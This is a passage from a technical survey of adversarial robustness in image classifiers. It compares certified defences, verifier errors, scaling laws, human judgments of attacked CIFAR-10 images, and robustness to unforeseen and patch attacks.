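The last row is less certain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images. The standard error is between four and five points, so the three-point gain at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. The gains at radii 1 and 3 are more convincing. When they reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, it scored 62% at radius 0.5, and fine-tuning on randomly chosen noise raised this to 68%.

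Smoothing certifies much higher accuracy than LipNeXt on ImageNet. At radius 1, even the 2019 smoothing result is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. One advantage is that smoothing can use large pretrained models, while a Lipschitz network has to be built and trained specially. The two are closer on CIFAR-10. In a comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, the best smoothing methods certify about 63% at radius 0.5, and LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. The best listed network keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5.

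### Why l2 and l-infinity certificates do not compare

It is tempting to set 74% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 beside 35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and conclude that the harder dataset has the better guarantee. The budgets are completely different. If an attacker changes each of d colour values by the same amount t, the l2 norm of the change is t√d. An l2 certificate with radius R therefore covers every l-infinity change of up to

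$$t = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, as in the cat-and-dog example, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 2.3/255 to every value. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only about 0.33/255 per value, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. To cover the leaderboard's l-infinity budgets, a certificate would need an l2 radius of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. The largest radius in the smoothing table, 3.0, covers about 2/255 per value on ImageNet.

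LipNeXt's ImageNet radius of 36/255 is tiny by this measure. An attacker limited to this radius can change 1,296 of the image's 150,528 values by one level each, or a single value by 36 levels.

The conversion is just as bad in the other direction. An l2 attacker can spend the whole budget on one value, so an l-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers only an l2 radius of 8/255, or 0.03. Each certificate is good for the norm it was built for and weak for the other. (Whether either norm describes what real attackers do is a separate question.)

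Smoothing can be designed for l-infinity budgets directly, but so far its certified accuracy is low. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a recent smoothing method reached a certified accuracy of at most 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

### What a certificate costs

Mao and colleagues took about 75 hours on one graphics processor to run verification of the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an average of 27 seconds per image. Training had taken about 10 hours. Much of the verification time goes to images that the verifier never resolves. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the best trade-offs stayed the same.

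A Lipschitz certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the margin comes with the prediction. Smoothing takes a lot of computation for every prediction, even one without a certificate, because the classifier must process many noisy copies of the input. The program abstains if the vote among these copies is too close. In the ImageNet tests by Hedayatnia and colleagues, each of the 10,000 copies per image passed through a diffusion model with 552 million weights and then a classifier with 87 million.

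All three methods also lower clean accuracy. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it falls from 91.27% with ordinary training to 78.82% with MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 54.28% at 8/255, where the network gets nearly half of all unaltered images wrong. For smoothing, the loss depends on the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) started from an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy. With the 2022 denoising method, accuracy fell to 69.6% at σ = 1 and 46.8% at σ = 2. The paper's own method lets the denoiser use the original image over several steps and keeps the total noise high enough for the guarantee to hold. This raised accuracy by at most five points, and accuracy at σ = 2 reached 48.0%.

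In deployment nobody knows the correct label, so a certificate for a new image proves only that the predicted label is stable, and that label may be wrong. The certificate is still useful to a defender, even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the change was smaller than the certified radius, the original image would have received the same label.

### Errors in the proofs

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Verifiers are complicated, and their mistakes are hard to notice because a wrong certificate looks the same as a correct one if no attack finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues built a test for this in *SoundnessBench* (2024). They trained networks to contain adversarial examples that standard attacks miss, so they knew in advance that certain claims of robustness were false. Some state-of-the-art verifiers certified these false claims,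 which exposed bugs in their code.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every intermediate result. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that an attacker can use the rounding errors to fool a network on an image that a verifier has certified.

Such errors have probably not distorted the CIFAR-10 figures much. When Mao and colleagues ran two verifiers on the same networks, the verifiers disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. However, both verifiers rest on the same principles, so they could share a mistake. Smoothing has an explicit error rate. At the usual setting, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong by chance, which Hu and colleagues consider too many for security-critical uses. Using more noisy copies would allow a lower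 error rate at the same radius but require more computation per image.

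## Why has progress slowed, and is there a ceiling?

The best CIFAR-10 networks withstand attacks of 8/255 on about 74% of test images, and that figure has hardly moved since 2024. There is evidence for two possible explanations. With adversarial training, each further percentage point may be far harder to gain than the last. Some attacked images may also no longer match their labels, in which case 100% would never have been a sensible target.

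### A formula for the loss under attack

Before they trained their 73.71% network, Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of training images. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images had seven levels of quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. An FID of 0 means a perfect match, and the levels ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. Almost every image appeared only once in a training run, so the results show how much new images improve robustness.

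Write N for the number of weights, D for the number of images, F for the FID and L for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The fitted formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it remains no matter how large the network and the dataset become. Poorer images make the third term larger and the second smaller, because there is less to gain from adding more of them.

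For the largest network in the experiments, with 316 million weights, and 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, for a total of 0.73. The third term, more than three quarters of the loss, would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality.

The other two terms fall slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much compute.

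### What more compute would buy

In the observed runs, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was very nearly a linear function of the loss L, 1.2575 − 0.7496L. Combining this with the formula gives the predictions below. The first row uses the same number of weights and training images as the 73.71% network, and the other rows assume the best split of compute between weights and images.

| Training compute (operations) | Best images in the study (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
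|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹ | 74% | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| unlimited | 84% | 90% |

AutoAttack scores tend to be about a point lower. The formula fits the first row well, since the real network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. In that row, perfect images would add four points without extra training compute, while about 7,000 times as much compute would add six.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict the plateau of 90% shown in the last cell. They estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people on this benchmark, even with perfect images. That is nearly a billion times what their best network used, and would take 25,000 H100 graphics processors about 3,000 years. The estimate is very sensitive to the target because the curve is almost flat near that level. In the table, going from 86% to 89% takes 100,000 times as much compute.

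The plateau is also uncertain. It lies far beyond any loss the experiments reached, and a second formula fitted to the same kind of data has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained in one particular way. Other architectures, such as the vision transformer that Wu and colleagues reported at 74.97%, may have different constants.

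An earlier study estimated even smaller gains from compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses, activation functions, numbers of attack steps and lengths of training. The best AutoAttack score at each level of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 60% to only 61.4%.

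This law greatly overstated the compute needed for further progress. Taken literally, it implies that going from 60% to 74% would take hundreds of millions of times more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% a few months later with perhaps 35 times the compute of the largest earlier run, judging by network sizes and image counts. The main difference was probably data. The earlier networks were trained on at most a million synthetic images, so much of their extra compute went into repeated passes over the same images or more attack steps. Debenedetti and colleagues did notice that networks trained with synthetic images benefited more from scale.

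Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a leading method, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images, for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%. Working from the paper and its code, they got only 59.92%. They checked their work carefully and could not find the cause, though they concede that an exact reproduction may be possible. The 3.7-point gap is almost half of the leaderboard's gain since October 2020. If small training details matter that much, some of the recorded progress may come from tuning that papers do not fully describe.

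Returns to scale can be better outside image classification. For spam classifiers built on language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to push one attack's success rate below 10% falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest models to 0.03% for the largest.

### Attacked images that people get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether their predicted plateau had a simpler cause. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled all of these attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They had no time limit, and they also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images too.

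The three people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the attacked images, around 25 points below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, usually because the attack had added features of another animal. In the rest, the attack had blurred or hidden the object so that no class was clear.

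To estimate a human score for the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right.

| | All attacked images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Three judges are too few to represent human vision, and these three belonged to the team that had predicted the plateau they were helping to explain. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew that the images had been attacked. The count of 727 also depends on their confidence ratings, and other people would probably rate some images differently.

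Two features of the design may make people look more accurate than they are. The study assumed that people would label 7,371 of the images correctly and did not check. The attack also targeted the network, so the score does not measure how people would do against images designed to fool them. But the attack did not cause every human error. If people were 25 points more accurate on the original images, they still mislabelled about 11% of them, and the attack accounts for only six or seven of the roughly 9.5 points of human error.

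The 90.46% is very close to the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both figures. But either number could easily be off by several points, so the match may be partly luck. The more basic finding, that changes of 8/255 can alter what people see, has some informal support elsewhere. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that was shown attacked images with a short list of classes and agreed with the attacker's label. However, the note argues in favour of a disputed defence, and successful attacks count less against that defence if they also change what people see.

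### Does robustness need more data?

Theorists had offered several reasons for low robust accuracy years before anyone fitted these formulas. One is that robust learning simply needs more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple task in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. As the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) summarizes the result, a linear classifier needs a constant number of examples to be accurate, but to be robust it needs a number that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the square root is about 55. (The theorem does not fix the multiplier for real photographs, so this is only a rough sense of scale.)

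The cat-and-dog classifier helps explain the gap. When trained on few examples, it gets thousands of weights slightly wrong. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary images, so accuracy hardly suffers, but an attacker can push every input in the direction that makes them add up. The gap holds for any training algorithm and type of model because it comes from how little information a small sample contains about the classes.

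The large gains from extra images on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation well. But synthetic images also brought such gains, so the original photographs must have contained useful information that ordinary adversarial training failed to extract. The apparent shortage of data was therefore partly due to the training method.

A shortage of data also cannot explain a plateau. In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, unlimited images would eliminate the second term but leave the third, which is 0.48 with perfect images.

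More training data may do very little to protect models against altered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers altered test images with colour shifts, geometric masks, noise and similar changes that did not depend on the model. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower success rate for these alterations, but models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Once the researchers separated the two effects, ten times the data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the model size lowered it by 12.5. Over the full range of dataset sizes, the data effect adds up to about two points.

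These figures don't directly measure robustness to AutoAttack, since nobody searched for the worst change to each image. They do agree with the CIFAR-10 results on the importance of data quality. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many web images nearly matched it. Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on masked images from ten classes. Even with the heaviest mask, people scored above 93%. The best models misclassified about 13% of the heavily masked images that people got right, so invalid images cannot explain that gap.

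### Is the trade-off with accuracy inevitable?

If robustness and clean accuracy conflict, a limit could persist with any amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a conflict exists in a toy task with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and thousands of weak ones. On that task, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

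The 19% follows from a short calculation. On 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that is 99% accurate is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four out of five of these conflicts. The attacker then reverses the weak features on the other 95% of inputs, which makes each one look exactly like a conflict from the opposite class. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, but they now point to the wrong class. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19%.

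In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the l-infinity distance from every CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the budget of 0.031. The three other datasets they checked also had gaps of at least three times the usual budget, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

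With such gaps, a perfect classifier exists in principle. It assigns each image to the nearest class. A horse picture that an attacker has moved by 0.031 is still within 0.031 of the horses and at least 0.18 from everything else, so the classifier still labels it a horse. This classifier would withstand changes of up to half the gap, about 27/255, on all the images measured.

The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class. Classes that are well separated in a dataset may also be closer together when every possible photograph is included. The proof therefore shows that the benchmark is solvable, but not how a network could learn the solution from 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the shortfall. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during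 training to reduce overfitting, improved both accuracy and robustness in two of the methods.

Later results mostly favour Yang and colleagues, since clean and robust accuracy on the leaderboard rose together between 2017 and 2024. But the weak features of the toy task seem to exist in real data too. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks restricted to easily disturbed features still classify medical images well above chance. Robust networks, which cannot rely on those features, were less accurate on clean images, and the drop was slightly larger at 8/255 than at 4/255. A network that must give up useful features before it finds better ones will lose accuracy, even if a perfect classifier exists.

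### Networks that ignore too much

A robust network ignores small changes, which can include changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where a change alters the true class of an image but the classifier keeps its old answer, the opposite of the usual adversarial error. Suppose a change of 8/255 makes a horse look like a dog. A network that is robust to every change up to that size must still label the picture "horse", and the benchmark counts that answer as correct.

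The human study shows that such pictures exist on CIFAR-10. In about 280 of them, or nearly 3% of the test set, the attack led most people to the same wrong class as the network. The benchmark counts these as failures even though the network changed its answer just as people did. People saw only the pictures that had fooled the network, so the study could not find pictures whose object had changed while the network's answer stayed the same. Some of the 7,371 successes may be of this kind, so the true share of invalid images could be higher than 7.3%.

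The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like it could be a dog or a horse after the ordinary ten-step training attack. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse. They present this as a preliminary observation and do not estimate how often it happens or how much it reduces accuracy.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks that resist attacks better also classify images more as people do. For pairs of networks from a group of four robust ImageNet networks, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes. This gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each image.

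On the images built to expose its errors, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The majority view of other people predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' low scores partly reflect the test's design. The two networks in a pair always disagree, so each human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks has to be about 50%. The test does show that no network was clearly more human-like than the others, since one that closely matched human judgement could have scored around 86%.

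A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people detectably more often, although 17 networks from near the top of a leaderboard are too few and too similar to rule out a modest link. These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because adversarial training only constrains a network's answers close to its training photographs, and these images need not be close to them.

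### How much of the gap belongs to the benchmark?

On CIFAR-10, the best network misclassifies 26.3% of images under attack. According to the human study, 7.3 points of that error come from invalid images and 19.0 from images that still show the right object. On valid images alone, the network is still 17 points behind the human estimate. Even if somewhat more of the images were invalid, the methods would still account for most of the shortfall.

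Invalid images also do not set a mathematical limit, although Bartoldson and colleagues write that perfect robustness is impossible. A photograph of a horse altered to look like a dog is still within 8/255 of the original and much further from any dog in the dataset, so the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues would label it a horse and be scored correct. A ceiling in the low nineties applies only to classifiers that classify an image by what it appears to show, which is the kind a user would normally want.

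Current methods have a lower ceiling. With the best synthetic images in the scaling study, they would reach about 84% with unlimited compute and 80% at 10²⁵ operations. Better images, architectures and training methods have each raised the ceiling before and could do so again.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark. This would be hard to do permanently, because an attack changes an image differently for each network, and an image that stays valid when one network is attacked may become invalid when another is. They also cite an experiment in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily than images made to attack ordinary ones. The share of invalid images may therefore grow as networks improve, and people would have to check the attacked images again for each new record.

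## Does robustness carry over to attacks it was not trained for?

The networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard were trained to resist l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and RobustBench tests them with changes of that kind and size. Attackers may instead alter a few pixels a lot, bend the picture slightly or shift its colours, and the same networks do much worse against such changes. Wang's WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 has about 71% robust accuracy in the standard test, but *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured an average of 35.8% over six attacks that the network had not been trained on.

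### Cubes, balls and diamonds

A third norm, l1, adds up the sizes of all the changes:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

A common l1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 2000/255, or about 7.8. With it, an attacker can change seven color values from 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

The l-infinity, l2 and l1 budgets each allow some changes that the others exclude. For an image with only two pixel values, the changes within an l-infinity budget fill a square, those within an l2 budget a circle, and those within an l1 budget a diamond. With 3,072 values, the square becomes a high-dimensional cube. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, each corner of the cube has an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of 96, far outside the usual l2 and l1 budgets of 0.5 and 7.8. An l2 or l1 attacker can leave the cube by making a large change to a single value.

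The cat-and-dog classifier spreads its decision over 3,072 weights of 0.01, while a second classifier uses only 16 inputs, each with a weight of 0.14. The table shows how far an attacker can shift each classifier's total.

| Classifier | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 16 weights of 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.10 |

Suppose two linear classifiers, one with its weight spread over many pixels and one with its weight concentrated on a few, both give a cat picture a score of 0.90. The l-infinity attacker fools only the spread-out classifier, the l1 attacker fools only the concentrated one, and the classifiers are equally robust under l2. The amount an l-infinity attack can shift the score depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, while the amount an l1 attack can shift it depends on the largest absolute value. Training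 against one attack can therefore favour weights that make the classifier more vulnerable to the other.

### Training against two attacks at once

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one type of attack can rule out robustness to another. They used the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a small l-infinity change reverses many weak features but cannot flip the one strong feature. An l1 change of size 2 can flip the strong feature, but doing so uses the whole budget, so the weak features stay the same.

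When a cat is under the l-infinity attack, its strong feature still indicates "cat" but its weak features indicate "dog". A dog under the l1 attack looks the same, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature to "cat" and left the weak ones at "dog". A classifier cannot tell these two inputs apart, so whenever it is right about one it is wrong about the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and their average is at most 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

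On real images the conflict is much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained the wide network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255. To defend against both attacks, they ran both on every image and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. In the last column of the table, the attacker also picks the more effective attack for each image.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Under l-infinity | Under l1 | Under either |
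|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against l-infinity attacks gave little protection from l1 attacks, but training against l1 protected fairly well against l-infinity. The network trained on both attacks was four to five points worse on each than the network trained on that attack alone. If robustness to one attack did not conflict with robustness to the other, a single network could have reached 66.2% in the last column.

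Rotations gave a similar result. When the attacker could choose between l-infinity noise and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels, the accuracy of the network trained on l-infinity noise fell from 71.0% to 8.7%. Training on both attacks raised it to 65.7%. But combining a smaller rotation with weaker noise on the same image reduced this to 56.0%, so resistance to each attack separately did not guarantee resistance to the two combined.

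The worst result was on handwritten digits. Networks trained separately against each attack had accuracies of 91.1% under l-infinity, 78.5% under l1 and 71.8% under l2, but the best network trained on all three attacks withstood all three on only 52.4% of images. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the failure to gradient masking. Networks trained against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, and most pixels in these images are black. An l2 attack can raise a few pixels above 0.3, but the gradient is zero below that threshold. PGD, which relies on gradients, therefore left the l-infinity network with 78.1% accuracy under l2, while a gradient-free attack left it with 14.0%. Networks trained on all three attacks also learned to ignore low pixel values.

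### One hundred and eighty attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Three kinds limit the size of the change to the image, measured by the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. A fourth limits a measure of how different the altered image looks from the original. The other five shift colours, move individual pixels slightly, stretch the image like a rubber sheet, or alter its compressed JPEG form in two ways.

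An accuracy of 30% may be poor against a weak attack but excellent against a strong one. Dai and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy against an attack by that of a small network trained against that attack at the same strength, and multiplied by 100. If a model scores 30% and the small network scores 60%, the model's ratio is 50.

The best average ratio over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best ratio any model achieved on its worst attack was 3.30. A specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every model had some attack under which it classified at most 3.3% of images correctly. Random guessing would get about 10% right, which is why Dai and colleagues describe all 16 models as worse than random.

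That description is accurate but depends on how strong the attacks are. The l-infinity attacks go up to 0.1, more than three times the usual budget, and at that size more of the altered images may no longer fit their labels. Still, under each model's worst attack, a specialist network trained for that attack was at least 30 times as accurate as the model, so the training did give some resistance.

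The model with the best average was trained on attacks in all three norms with extra data. A model trained only on l2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44 and had higher accuracy on clean images (91.79% versus 88.87%). Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and no model averaged more than 38.48 against elastic stretching of the image.

The methods that raised scores on the main leaderboard were much less useful here. Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on perceptual attacks, and the two smaller ones generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. A million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but left the worst case about the same. Longer training improved the average but worsened the worst case, because the networks became less robust to stretching.

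More recently, Talluri reported a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of attack on leading CIFAR-10 models. This is one researcher's measurement with their own software, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the problem persists.

### Larger budgets

Every image has a smallest change that makes a given network fail, and robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images for which that change is larger than ε. How robust accuracy falls as ε grows therefore depends on how the smallest change varies between images. For the linear classifier, an image needs a total above 0.48 to stay correctly classified at 4/255, above 0.96 at 8/255 and above 1.93 at 16/255. RobustBench measures accuracy at only one budget besides ε = 0, and two classifiers with equal accuracy at 8/255 could differ greatly at 16/255.

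With a perturbation budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy already drops steeply at much smaller budgets, even if the defender trains a new network for each one. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under PGD when trained and tested at 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh's version, trained and tested at 4/255, had 71.0%.

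Training with a larger budget as a precaution can reduce protection against other kinds of attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on attacks that a defender might not expect. One attack covers the image with artificial snow and uses gradients to choose the flakes' brightness and direction. The optimized flakes are fainter than random ones but cause more errors. Other attacks add fog or striped noise to the image, alter its JPEG encoding, stretch it, or use an l1 budget.

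The scores below compare each model with specialists, as in MultiRobustBench, and average over six strengths. Budgets are in levels out of 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under l-infinity | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
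| l-infinity, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 2,400 levels | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks it did not include, since even the worst of these robust models scored more than twice as high as the ordinary one. But raising the l-infinity training budget from 8 levels to 32 increased the score against l-infinity attacks by 5.5 points and lowered the average score against unforeseen attacks by 10.4 points. Training on l2 attacks carried over better to unforeseen attacks. Its budget of 2,400, spread evenly over a full-sized image, changes each value by only about 6 levels.

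How much robustness appears to carry over also depends on the strength of the test attack. One l2-trained model seemed to resist stretching well when the distortions were small, but under larger ones, little of its robustness carried over. The benchmark in a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* has nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new.

### New photographs and unfamiliar attacks

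Even if the attacker stays within the expected budget, the photographs a network classifies in practice may differ from those in the test set. OODRobustBench attacks networks with the usual budget on newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. It also runs six unfamiliar attacks on the original test images. For the CIFAR-10 networks below, these are a larger l-infinity budget of 12/255, an l2 budget of 0.5, a colour attack, a spatial attack and two perceptual attacks.

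Li and colleagues tested 706 models. Each model needed 80 evaluations, 79 of them on shifted images, not counting tests with unfamiliar attacks. They therefore replaced AutoAttack with an attack that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

| Network | Standard test | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Carmon's network, 2019 | 59.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
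| Gowal's network, 2020 | 66.0% | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| Wang's network, 2023 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Pang's network, 2020 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| Bai's pair of networks, 2023 | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |

Progress on the leaderboard carried over to shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, but the gains were smaller. From TRADES to Wang's network, accuracy rose by 18.1 points in the standard test, 12.8 on shifted images and 9.3 under unfamiliar attacks.

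Shifted images are harder to classify even without an attack, and the clean accuracy of Wang's network drops from 93.2% to 76.0% on them. The attack also becomes more effective, causing the network to misclassify about 24% of the ordinary test images it had classified correctly and 42% of the shifted ones. A few networks fail badly on particular shifts. One lost 46 percentage points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, while the average network lost 9.

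Pang's and Bai's networks did far better under unfamiliar attacks than their standard scores would predict. They may be more robust, but Bai's entry combines two networks, and unusual designs have often weakened the attack without making the network more robust. Both scores need to be checked with attacks tailored to the networks before anyone relies on them.

Networks trained on l2 attacks lost the most, an average of 42 points under unfamiliar attacks, compared with 18 for l-infinity networks. Much of this is because they were trained with an l2 budget of 0.5, while the test included l-infinity changes of 8/255, whose l2 norm can reach 1.74. The l2 networks did well in MultiRobustBench partly because its average includes many weak attacks.

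For most shifts in the data, a network's robust accuracy is linearly related to its standard score. From this relationship, Li and colleagues predicted that current methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet photographs. More data, larger networks and newer architectures mostly gave little or no benefit beyond what the relationship predicts. Robustness to norm attacks poorly predicted robustness to colour, spatial and perceptual attacks.

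### Patches and printed objects

An attacker with a sticker can change a small area of an image without limit but cannot change the rest. Kang and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind, which used patches on stop signs and printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. They left such attacks out of their benchmark because the attacks need physical objects and suit only certain images. MultiRobustBench and OODRobustBench do not include patches either.

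Norm budgets describe patch attacks poorly because even a small patch can far exceed them. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of an ImageNet picture. Changing every pixel value in it by half the full range produces an l2 norm of about 28, more than nine times the largest radius (3.0) in the ImageNet smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues. The l-infinity norm of the same change is 0.5, about 32 times the leaderboard's ImageNet budget.

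On the other hand, a defender can exploit the fact that a patch is in one place. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers parts of the image with masks. The defender chooses a set of masks such that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that label.
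2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it in turn.
3. If a minority answer survives every second mask, return it. Otherwise return the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the classifier still gives the correct label whenever a mask hides the patch. Step 3 therefore rejects any wrong minority answer, because one of the second masks hides the patch, and it never rejects the correct answer. This proves that the defence works against every patch up to the chosen size, however the attacker designs it.

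On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The defender must classify many masked copies of each image and assume a maximum patch size. The proof does not cover several separate patches or faint changes across the whole image.

### Preparing for more than one attack

Training on several attacks works if the defender knows which attacks to expect, but running every attack on every image makes computation grow with the number of attacks. Dai and colleagues describe two variants that need less computation. One runs a single PGD search and at each step chooses the norm that raises the loss most. The other picks one attack at random for each image and encourages similar predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions. The random variant had the highest average score in MultiRobustBench.

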